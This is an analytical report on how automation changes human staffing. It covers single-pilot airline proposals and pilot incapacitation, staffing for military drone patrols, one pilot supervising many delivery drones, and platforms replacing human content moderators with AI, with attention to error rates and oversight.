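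Fatigue is probably the most common reason a pilot becomes impaired. In an EASA survey, 4,161 pilots reported what kinds of incapacitation or impairment they had seen, and 1,619 of them mentioned fatigue, more than any other cause. Among all respondents, 3,369 had seen a colleague with closed eyes. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, calculate from the same survey that pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in 1,000 flight hours. That would be about once in 200 solo periods of two and a half hours.

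The survey probably overstates the risk of pilot incapacitation. Its respondents said they had taken over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once in 20 years, or roughly once in 10,000 flight hours. Zon and Roelen put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among older airline pilots at around one in a million. If that figure is per flight hour, the survey's rate is 100 times as high. The definitions differ, because total incapacitation isn't always sudden; food poisoning, for example, can disable a pilot gradually. A few extreme answers also raised the survey's averages, and pilots who had seen a colleague fall ill may have been more likely to respond.

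In the 1980s, US investigators recorded 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. In 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely. This contrast strongly supports having a second pilot, though accident files may leave out lone pilots who recovered and landed. Some small aircraft can now divert and land by themselves if the pilot stops responding.

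### The finding

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They gave most weight to sleep inertia, detecting incapacitation, and the loss of cross-checking, in which one pilot reviews the other's actions. Software can check some predictable actions, but they found no substitute for a colleague who questions a decision.

The study could not test the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so it did not show that one-pilot cruise is less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of those systems, and the simulators represented existing cockpits. The researchers could still identify what the systems would have to do. Because the standard is equal safety, the manufacturers have to prove that the systems work.

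EASA responded by concentrating its rulemaking on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews. Systems that monitor a pilot's alertness or reduce workload will have to be shown to work with both pilots at the controls before the agency considers removing one. This lets an airline check the alertness monitor's readings against the other pilot's observations. Drowsiness should provide plenty of cases for this comparison, but if sudden collapse occurs once per million flight hours, collecting 30 real cases would take about 30 million hours.

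### Manufacturers and unions

Europe's main aircraft manufacturers were "confident that the objective in terms of safety is achievable", according to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*. Some evidence supports their confidence. Airbus already offers aircraft that can automatically descend after losing cabin pressure and steer away from an imminent collision with another aircraft. Pilots in the Munich experiment credited the A350's automation with making the hydraulic failure manageable. One captain said the failure would have been "really hard" in the older A330 or A340.

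The Air Line Pilots Association, which once argued for three-person crews, now defends two-person crews. It argues that pilots sitting side by side coordinate through gestures as well as speech, catch each other's errors and can take over immediately. It also cites studies in which two-pilot crews controlled the flight path better than smaller crews. NASA and the FAA compared three crew configurations. The Flight Safety Foundation describes this research as an attempt to quantify what human pilots contribute. The researchers hoped to use the results to design automation that helps two-pilot crews and might eventually allow smaller ones.

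The second pilot matters more than the third did, so the union shouldn't be dismissed just because its warnings about two-person crews did not come true. Suppose each person misses one error in ten, independently of the others. Three people together then miss one error in 1,000, two miss ten and one misses 100. Removing the third person adds nine missed errors per 1,000, while removing the second adds 90. The Asiana crash shows that people in real crews do not miss errors independently, so a second person helps less than this. But a lone pilot has no colleague to catch even the errors that another person would easily see.

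Unions and manufacturers both have money at stake. The 1981 task force accepted that unions were protecting jobs and manufacturers were protecting sales, but judged both to be sincere about safety. Public debate has been more difficult this time. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and two pilots' federations among the groups the European project consulted. But because the subject was so sensitive, the project dropped its plans for social media and public conferences, and EASA asked it to stop promoting the project's website. EASA did publish the technical reports, including the results that count against the manufacturers' proposal.

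### Applying this to other sectors

The experiments on waking and returning to work apply to any operator that keeps people on call. A remote assistant who gets a call at 3 a.m. may need half an hour to think clearly, but most of the queue in the robotaxi blackout example formed in five minutes. An operator should also expect people to delay calling for backup, and can reduce that delay by setting a clear rule for when to call. All nine lone pilots in Munich called for help after the first hydraulic warning, because their instructions required it.

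Cross-checking is easier to keep at a remote desk than in a cockpit, because an airline has to carry the second pilot for the whole flight. A company could send only its riskiest questions, such as whether a school bus is loading children, to two agents separately and keep the car stopped if they disagree. If those questions make up 5% of requests and take the usual time to answer, the agents' total workload rises by 5%.

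Aviation's safety record is less transferable. Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show the regulator that the minimum crew can handle the workload, and pilots need licenses and regular checks. US robotaxi companies largely set their own remote staffing levels and training. Airline pilots could also threaten to strike and get a presidential inquiry, whereas a remote agent who thinks a desk is understaffed can usually only tell a supervisor.

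## Did removing the pilot from the aircraft reduce the staff?

Airlines shrank their cockpit crews by replacing one job after another with equipment. The US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones, used for surveillance and airstrikes, still needed a pilot on the ground, and one continuous patrol took about 170 people. Delivery drones fly themselves, and in simulation one pilot has supervised more than 70 of them. Autonomy accounts for most of the difference in how many pilots each drone needs, but most of the people who supported a military patrol were not pilots.

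### The staff behind one patrol

A combat air patrol keeps a drone over an area day and night. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the staff for one Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170 people. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the staff for a 24-hour patrol with four aircraft by role. The table combines people who do the same job at different sites.

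| Role | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 | Aircraft, ground stations and other equipment |
| Leadership | 39 | Managing the teams |
| Video crew | 30 | Analyzing what the cameras record |
| Weapons tactics | 16 | Mission |
| Pilots | 14 | Flying, including takeoff and landing |
| Sensor operators | 14 | Operating the cameras and other sensors |
| Signals intelligence | 12 | Mission |
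| Mission coordinators | 10 | Mission |
| Total | 212 | |

The total is higher than the magazine's, probably because the two counts come from different years or include different support staff. Pilots are a small minority in both counts. If software had replaced all 14 pilots, the patrol would still have needed 198 people, 7% fewer than before.

Remote flight creates some extra work. A small crew near the runway handles takeoff and landing, while another crew flies the rest of the mission from a control center. The Guardian's graphic appears to place four pilots and four sensor operators at the runway and eight maintenance workers at the control center. Those 16 people are about 8% of the total.

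The mission creates far more jobs. The video crew, weapons tactics staff, sensor operators, signals intelligence staff and mission coordinators total 82 people, or 39%, not counting their managers. The Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, shows the effect more clearly. An Air Force spokesman, Maj. Richard Johnson, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one of its patrols took about 260 people, some 160 of them imagery analysts. He warned against comparing the two patrols directly because the aircraft provide such different intelligence, but that difference explains the extra analysts.

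None of this shows that taking the pilot out of the aircraft increased the staff, because neither count compares crewed and uncrewed aircraft on the same mission. A crewed aircraft watching the same area around the clock would also need mechanics, analysts and several crews.

Dividing the work can change who does it, even if the total stays the same. IDA, a US defense research institute, split large-drone missions into launch and recovery, transit, surveillance, and weapons use. It found that government civilians could do some of these, leaving uniformed staff to concentrate on combat.

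### Crew shortages as the patrols multiplied

On May 1, 2008, the Air Force began its 24th Predator patrol, which gave it twice as many patrols as a year earlier, two years ahead of schedule, according to *Predator Combat Air Patrols Double in One Year* (2008). By early 2015, its target for drone patrols was 65.

Crew planning did not keep up. *Air Force*, an April 2014 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, says the Air Force set a crew ratio (the number of pilots per patrol) for some units in 2008 but left out some of the tasks those units performed. Officials acknowledged that the ratio was too low, but the Air Force had not updated it. Air Force guidance warned that low crew ratios cause "flight safety to suffer", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*.

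Pilots covered the shortage by working longer hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Don't Fear the Reaper* reports that they often worked up to 13 hours a day for six or seven days before a day off. If each person works six 13-hour days a week, or 78 hours, 2.2 people can fill a seat around the clock, compared with 4.2 at 40 hours a week. An employer can therefore hide a shortage of nearly half its crew for as long as people tolerate the schedule.

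The shortage also made it harder to train new pilots, because the Air Force could not spare experienced ones from missions to teach. It was training about 190 new drone pilots a year and needed 300. In April 2015, Defense Secretary Ashton Carter approved a reduction from 65 patrols to 60. At the Guardian's figure of 14 pilots per patrol, that would have freed about 70 pilots, fewer than the annual training shortfall of about 110.

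Five years later, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) still found too few pilots and sensor operators to meet the Air Force's staffing targets. The Air Force wanted enough of both by 2024 to give crews regular breaks from combat operations, but it was not tracking its progress. GAO also found that shift work and the intensity of operations were straining crews.

Between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, the Air Force met its target for bringing in new drone pilots only once and never met its target for sensor operators, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's drone operations, expected to replace 30% of its drone pilots every year.

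These reviews show a persistent shortage and strain on crews, but they do not measure how many more mistakes tired crews made. The Air Force's experience is still a warning to any company that sets a staffing ratio early in a program and then expands, because it is easy to count seat time and overlook training, briefings and other duties.

### One pilot and 76 delivery drones

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, let researchers test its pilots with many more aircraft than they normally supervised. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports results from six pilots, who each spent two one-hour sessions in Wing's simulator. The first session had an average of 27 to 31 drones in the air, and the second had an average of 76 and a peak of 96.

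The simulated drones took orders and delivered packages by themselves. The pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and could pause new departures. The researchers used heart rate, eye movements and other signals to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload.

No pilot's estimated workload reached overload in either session. With more drones in the air, the pilots used the displays 22% less often and answered 96% of the questions about the situation correctly, up from 93%.

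The clearest failures involved the weather. Near the end of each session, the researchers changed a line of weather text to conditions in which the pilot should have paused departures. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused them about two minutes later, probably because they had not noticed the change, and three still had not after almost six minutes. In the second session, the researchers recorded only one such failure at the later check.

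Practice probably explains that improvement, since every pilot flew the larger fleet second, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more drones from the effect of experience. Missing a forecast is more serious with 76 drones in the air than with 27, even if the pilot is no more likely to miss one.

Adams and colleagues had predicted workload with a formula in which each extra drone adds less work than the one before:

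w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the pilot's workload, a is the workload from one drone, n is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers set r, which controls how fast workload grows, at 0.5. With that value, nearly tripling the fleet from 27 drones to 76 raises the predicted workload by only about a fifth. Even so, the model overestimated the workload. With the unexpected events included, the full model predicted averages of 78 and 92, well into overload.

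The results support the conclusion that when drones rarely need individual help, the number of drones is a poor measure of the pilot's workload. The fan-out formula for remote operators gives a similar answer if each robot can run alone for a very long time. The researchers went further and wrote that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, but six pilots from one company are not enough evidence for that.

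The pilots in the test also did not have to talk to staff at the launch sites, which could be a demanding part of the job. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that Adams told a July 2025 meeting of government, industry and academic specialists that communication changed workload more than the number of aircraft did.

### Where supervision of many aircraft breaks down

Sudden increases in the number of drones can hurt an operator's performance even when a steady number is manageable. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its color.

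Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When eight were added, participants were less accurate than when they had already been watching the larger number, and when eight were removed, they were more accurate than usual for the smaller number. The participants were online volunteers, and real software could often report a missing drone automatically, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many drones a trained pilot can supervise. It is still a reason to transfer aircraft gradually when a colleague goes off duty.

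*GURU* (2026) summarizes field trials from a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots. The person managed the task, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

That person also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles on one team in the same program. A commander followed the mission, an operator turned the plan into instructions for the robots, and a "health engineer" watched the network and individual machines. A field operations officer and support staff handled the equipment on the ground. A ratio of one operator to 100 robots leaves out the other four roles.

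Under a plan from NASA's Langley Research Center, an operator passes an "unhealthy" aircraft to another operator, who can give it full attention. The first operator keeps the rest. This works for an isolated fault if a colleague is free, but a storm can make every aircraft in the area unhealthy at once.

### Rules for delivery drones

The basic US rule for small drones allows one person to fly or observe only one at a time, according to CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. A company needs special permission from the FAA for one person to supervise more, and each approval sets its own limit.

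The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed one Wing pilot to operate up to 50 drones, the highest number in a Wing approval, but only from May 28 to August 31, 2025, and only in areas closed to everyone except participants. It therefore did not allow one pilot to supervise 50 deliveries over an ordinary neighborhood. Each drone also needed an independent system that could bring it down safely within the closed area if its control system failed.

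Companies have reduced other staff under separate approvals. Katzwer (2024) reported that in July 2024 the FAA let Wing and its competitor Zipline fly in shared airspace near Dallas without visual observers, the people who watch the sky around a drone. According to an FAA letter, UPS's drone subsidiary planned to move its pilots from the launch sites to a center in Kentucky, where they would fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. A central team can share work between sites, but moving pilots to one place does not by itself change how many drones each pilot may fly.

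In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would replace many individual waivers with permits for smaller operations and certificates for larger or riskier ones. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that a certified company would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate, so a growing company could recruit from a much larger pool than the Air Force could.

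The proposal sets no national limit on drones per person. The FAA would decide case by case on plans to fly several at once. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* by Nilsson (2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Companies should set the ratio by how many drones a coordinator can safely manage in an emergency. In the Wing experiment, a company looking only at average workload would have missed the pilots' slow response to bad weather.

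Some operators object that the rule would take away the human fallback, because coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drone directly, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry already relies on technology more than on human intervention for safety. The FAA's approach makes sense for a person responsible for dozens of drones, who could hand-fly only one of them, but it requires the drone to be able to land safely without a pilot.

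The rule was not yet final in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since July 10 and that the legal deadline for issuing it was December 7. In January, the FAA had reopened public comment on how drones and crewed aircraft should detect and give way to each other.

That dispute affects staffing because the Wing pilots made 68% to 79% of their inputs on the display of crewed air traffic. Software that reliably avoids crewed aircraft would remove much of the pilot's work. But the display relied on position signals broadcast by the aircraft, and some small aircraft do not send them, so having more people watch the same screen would not help find those aircraft.

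### Autonomy, mission and the cost of a lost aircraft

If one pilot could supervise 76 delivery drones at a time, supervising them around the clock would take about 0.06 employed pilots per drone in the air. The Guardian's military patrol had 14 pilots for its one continuous flight, about 250 times as many per aircraft. Autonomy is the most likely reason for most of that gap, since a delivery drone handles a routine flight without anyone at the controls.

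Better autonomy would reduce the patrol's total staff much less than a delivery service's. Every hour of surveillance produces more video for someone to examine, while a delivery ends when the customer has the package. If the Air Force had used self-flying aircraft to run more patrols, it would have needed fewer pilots per patrol but more analysts overall.

The consequences of losing an aircraft also matter, though nobody has measured their effect on staffing. Chris Lyman of the US Army told the July 2025 meeting that an operator's role depends partly on whether the Army must keep an aircraft or can abandon it. When something fails, a small delivery drone can return, hold its position or descend. A company can accept losing the drone more easily than an uncontrolled landing, because a drone over a neighborhood has to come down without hitting anyone.

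Delivery companies also need workers on the ground, and the number of drones per pilot doesn't include them. In August 2026, Amazon was expanding drone delivery to nearly 500 cities (Gunn, 2026, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*). If each city needed ten people to load, charge and repair the drones, Amazon would employ about 5,000 ground workers, no matter how few pilots it had.

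## What happened when platforms replaced human moderators with AI?

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to replace many of their human reviewers with software within weeks. YouTube's removals roughly doubled, and half of the appeals against them succeeded. Facebook acted on about half as much self-harm content as in the previous quarter. Meta and TikTok are now replacing reviewers by choice, with better software. TikTok's EU moderation staff has shrunk by about 41% since October 2024, but it is impossible to tell from the published error rates whether its moderation has become more or less accurate.

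### From upload to appeal

Most posts never reach a human reviewer. The stages that involve people match the kinds of oversight work in a robotaxi program fairly well.

| Stage | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Software scans uploads and flags or removes some of them | Monitoring, which people do only by checking samples |
| Human review | A reviewer decides what to do with a post that software or a user has flagged | Incident response |
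| Appeal | Another reviewer looks again after the user objects | Incident response |
| Escalation | Specialists gather more information and decide | Human fallback |

According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube creators have 30 days to appeal a removal, and a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles the appeal. Platforms escalate cases that nobody can settle from the post alone. For example, Facebook needs information from someone such as a family member before it removes a dead person's account (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*).

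Appeals reveal wrongful removals much better than they reveal harmful posts that the software missed. A creator whose video is wrongly removed has a reason to appeal. When software leaves a harmful post up, nobody receives a notice, and the platform may not find out unless a user reports it.

The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, also lets users take disputes to independent bodies outside the company. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It accepts complaints about both removed posts and harmful posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

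### YouTube in spring 2020

The San Francisco blackout multiplied the requests that reached Waymo's agents. The pandemic instead took away many of the platforms' reviewers at once, and the platforms fell back on software. The classifiers of 2020 were much less capable than today's language models, so their error rates are out of date, but the episode still shows what reviewers had been doing.

YouTube's software normally flagged videos for human reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter. With fewer reviewers during the pandemic, the company could either remove only the videos its remaining staff could check or let software remove more videos without a check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says the company chose the second option, knowing that some harmless videos would come down. In signal detection terms, it lowered the amount of evidence it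 required before removing a video.

The figures below come from YouTube's quarterly reports, some of them through coverage in Tubefilter (2020), MyJoyOnline and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last row comes from Google's report for a later quarter, early 2025 at the latest.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
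|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% | 4 |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | About 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 14 |
| Later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% | 8 |

TheWrap gives 5.6 million removals for early 2020 instead of 6.1 million. The lower number fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. YouTube changed its method of counting appeals in June 2020 and corrected its reinstatement data for late 2019, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.

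Removals rose most steeply where YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Removals for violent extremism went from about 260,000 to 921,000. In child safety, the software also took down dares and other videos posted innocently.

YouTube's removals increased by more than five million in the second quarter, but appeals increased by only about 160,000. YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals, which still took far less work than reviewing every flagged video would have. It reduced the work largely by making creators responsible for finding the mistakes, and fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. If the software wrongly removed a million videos that reviewers would have cleared, YouTube restored only about one in six of them.

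Creators also had less reason to appeal than usual, because YouTube stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count against a channel) for most removals that no person had reviewed. This was fairer to creators, but it probably left more mistakes undiscovered.

### Facebook in spring 2020

Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020. In the following quarter, it took action on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech, up from 9.6 million. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributes the increase to better detection software and its expansion to more languages.

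By contrast, the amount of self-harm content Facebook acted on fell from 5 million pieces in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). The absence of reviewers cannot explain most of the first drop, because they were at work until March, but it better explains the 46% drop in the second quarter.

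Rosen explains that losing reviewers can have such a large effect because their decisions help train software that finds identical or nearly identical posts. When one reviewer identifies a new self-harm image, that decision may lead to the removal of many copies that the software could not otherwise have matched.

Facebook's appeals fell sharply in the same quarter, but only because the company could not always offer them, so the low number was not a sign of accurate moderation. Facebook let users register disagreement instead, and restored some posts after reviewing those responses. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), the shortage of reviewers also stopped it from measuring the prevalence of some violations, meaning the share of views that go to forbidden content. The shortage therefore weakened two important checks on Facebook's software when the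 company depended on that software most.

### What went back to people

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. According to Tubefilter (2020), its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper as saying that the software had removed too much borderline material. YouTube assigned the returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most effect.

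Facebook assigned human reviewers to the most sensitive material first, including suicide, self-injury and child nudity. On Instagram, which Facebook owned, actions on self-harm content rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third. Actions on child nudity and sexual exploitation doubled to 1.0 million. Actions on hate speech on Facebook barely changed, at 22.1 million.

This pattern suggests that hate speech enforcement had come to depend mainly on software, while enforcement on self-harm and child safety still depended on people. But Rosen also reports that the software improved during the third quarter, so the return of staff cannot explain the whole recovery. These counts also do not measure how much harmful material people posted, which may have changed during lockdown.

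### Meta's move to language models

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, began its current transition under much better conditions because it could test new software while its reviewers were still working. In May 2025 it said that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WYSU (2025).

On March 19, 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies. Meta has paid firms such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The change would happen "over the next few years", as Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports, and would affect thousands of contract workers.

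Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased handover. Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares the model's answers with those of its most experienced reviewers. It switches to the model only if the model consistently does better than the existing system. People will still write the rules, train and check the models, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and handle reports to the police.

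Meta supported the plan with results from early tests:

| Area | Reported result | What Meta did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | Found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught | How many legitimate messages or accounts the system flagged |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Caught more than twice as much as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes | The number of posts tested and how Meta identified mistakes |
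| Impersonation of public figures | Cut user reports by 80% | Impersonators whom users did not notice |

The scam result is good evidence that software can do work that people were not doing, but it is little help in judging whether software can replace the reviewers who handle a disputed joke or a news photograph. Another advantage of software is language coverage. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Hiring enough reviewers for every small language would be difficult.

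The transition then sped up. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company aimed to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper cited four sources familiar with the plan, which covers both advertisements and posts, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

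Accounts of the report differ on timing and scope. 凤凰网科技 says Meta replaced the first half during 2026, whereas The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025. Social Media Today (2026) applies the 90% target to nearly all content, a broader claim than the other accounts make. The scope matters for staffing because a target for only a few high-volume categories, such as spam, would leave many more reviewers in place.

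Handling time also affects how much work is left for people, as it does at a remote assistance desk. If people still handle one request in ten, but those requests take three times as long as the average request did before, their work falls by 70% instead of 90%.

### Employees' warnings

Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. They also complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta rejects the criticism and denies that cost is the reason for the change, which could save it billions of dollars a year.

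Both sides could be right about the errors. Suppose human reviewers make 100,000 mistakes in a million decisions. Models that made 13% fewer would still make 87,000, and employees could easily find bad removals. If cheaper decisions led Meta to check 20% more posts, the total would rise to about 104,000, even though the error rate had fallen. The average error rate can also fall while the rate in one serious category rises.

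The employees have the stronger case about pace. In March the plan was supposed to take a few years, but it had a target of over 90% for some content by December. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark model during the rollout. Test results for one model do not apply to another, and the published figures do not identify which model made 13% fewer errors. Meta has promised to test every model before deployment, and publishing the results would answer this objection.

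As of early December 2026, a few weeks before the year-end deadline, most of the visible changes since June had been to jobs. Meta's cuts put more than a thousand jobs in Dublin at risk, including 720 at a contractor that moderated content and trained AI (RMIT's *The Repost*, 2026). In September, a former Meta trainer warned that human reviewers remained essential for protecting children (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*).

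Job losses among moderators don't always show that AI replaced them. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. A minority union asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation against workers for exercising their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

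### TikTok's smaller workforce

TikTok's reports under the Digital Services Act give the clearest count of moderators over time. It had 6,354 people moderating for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler (2026). The 2026 figure was 64 higher than in the previous half-year, so the decline had stopped, at least temporarily. TikTok's EU audience grew by 9 million over those six months, to 189 million monthly users.

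In August 2026, TikTok began offering redundancy terms to staff in Dublin. It planned to create 320 new posts there but employ about 300 fewer people overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). That implies cutting roughly 620 existing jobs. RMIT reports that the cuts were mostly in trust and safety, the department responsible for moderation, and that TikTok also mentioned "business partnerships", which could mean outsourcing.

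Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, also reports that the platforms were moving part of the work elsewhere while investing in AI. A smaller office in Dublin may therefore mean that software now does the work, or that people in another country do it for another employer.

| Period | Removals in the EU | Automated, without human review | Reported accuracy |
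|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 27.8 million | Not given here | 99.2%, for its moderation systems |
| July–December 2025 | 112 million | 93.8% | 97.6%, for automated decisions |
| January–June 2026 | 104 million | 94.1% | Not given here |

The figures for the first two periods come from TikTok (2025) and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. On these numbers, automated systems took about 105 million actions in the second half of 2025. If 2.4% were wrong, the systems made about 2.5 million mistakes in those six months, compared with about 220,000 in the first half of the year by the same calculation.

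The later total includes comments for the first time, along with videos, livestreams, advertisements and product listings, so it does not show that TikTok's software became eleven times worse. A short comment may be harder to judge than a video, and there are far more comments. The accuracy figures may also cover different sets of decisions. TikTok would have to publish the later rate without comments to show whether its older systems had improved.

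### Why the error rates are hard to compare

Meta's headline figure has a different denominator, which is all the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of that content in a quarter (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). People produced hundreds of billions of posts and comments in that time. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million items. If it removed a billion items altogether, up to a fifth of its removals could have been wrong.

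Meta reported a steady rate of mistakes for the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of false positives more than doubled. Wrongful removals can grow this much while a mistake rate based on all content remains tiny. The increase came before the March announcement, and it does not show that language models were responsible.

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeals systems in two years, and the platforms overturned about 30% of them, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents the nearly 50 million reversals as a success for users' rights. The reversals helped those users, but they also mean the platforms could not defend that many of their original decisions.

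The 30% covers only appealed decisions, so it doesn't measure the share of all decisions that were wrong. People who believe they broke no rule are more likely to appeal, which raises the success rate. Making appeals easier can lower it by attracting weaker cases. YouTube's 15% success rate in the later quarter could therefore reflect more accurate removals, more weak appeals or stricter reviewers.

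A random sample avoids this problem because every decision has the same chance of being rechecked, whether or not anyone complains. To measure an error rate of about 2.4% to within a tenth of a percentage point, a platform would have to recheck about 90,000 decisions. At 30 seconds each, that would take 750 hours. Measuring the rate separately in all 24 official EU languages would take 18,000 hours, or about 20 people working full-time for six months. The reviewers would also have to sample posts that the software left up, since they couldn't find what it missed by checking only removals.

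### Where the human work went

TikTok's EU moderation workforce has clearly shrunk. Some work has moved to later stages of the pipeline, but probably not enough to replace the lost jobs.

Appeals are the easiest part to measure. Between late 2019 and the later quarter in the table, YouTube's removals grew by about 60%, while appeals more than quadrupled. Reviewing appeals now mostly means confirming removals, since 85% failed. The EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. If each of the 165 million complaints took a person two minutes, they would have required about 1,500 full-time staff across all platforms, fewer than the roughly 2,600 moderation staff that TikTok alone cut in the EU.

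Meta's new AI support assistant also helps users manage appeals, according to Engadget, although people still make the final decision when someone contests a disabled account. If software prepares each case and a person only approves the result, the two minutes could shrink to a few seconds, and the second look would be less useful.

Auditing needs far fewer people than reviewing because the size of an audit depends mainly on how many languages and types of content a platform wants to measure, and hardly at all on how many posts it handles. But auditors need more skill than reviewers, because they have to judge cases that both the software and an ordinary reviewer might get wrong.

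Labelling jobs do not look secure for moderators either. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. The models will need new examples as slang and scams change, and Meta will need experienced reviewers to compare the models against in its tests. But RMIT reports that in February 2026 Meta ended a contract that had employed more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya. It also describes the wider industry shifting from basic labelling to work by specialists, some with doctorates. The new jobs may go to different people in different countries.

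Hard cases will probably be the last work that human moderators lose to AI. Meta is keeping its highest-risk decisions with people and plans to strengthen its own specialist team. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the remaining moderators work on review, appeals, audits or escalations, because no published count gives that breakdown.

### Exposure and workload

Moderators see material that most users never do, including beheadings, child abuse and self-harm. A former Facebook moderator quoted by RMIT said that a casual viewer can scroll past a disturbing video, but a moderator has to watch it to the end and find the exact violation. Doctors diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 140 former moderators at one consultancy.

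Meta says AI will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content. If it does, fewer people will have to watch such material, which is a strong argument for automation. The effect on the remaining moderators is less certain, because it depends on which posts the software leaves for them.

Suppose a hypothetical queue has 1,000 posts, 50 of them graphic. Software handles 90% of the ordinary posts but only half of the graphic ones, because people still have to judge whether a violent video is propaganda or news. That leaves 120 posts for moderators, 25 of them graphic. Moderators as a group now see half as much graphic material, but if the company cuts staff in proportion to the queue and each remaining moderator reviews as many posts a day as before, each sees about four times as much.

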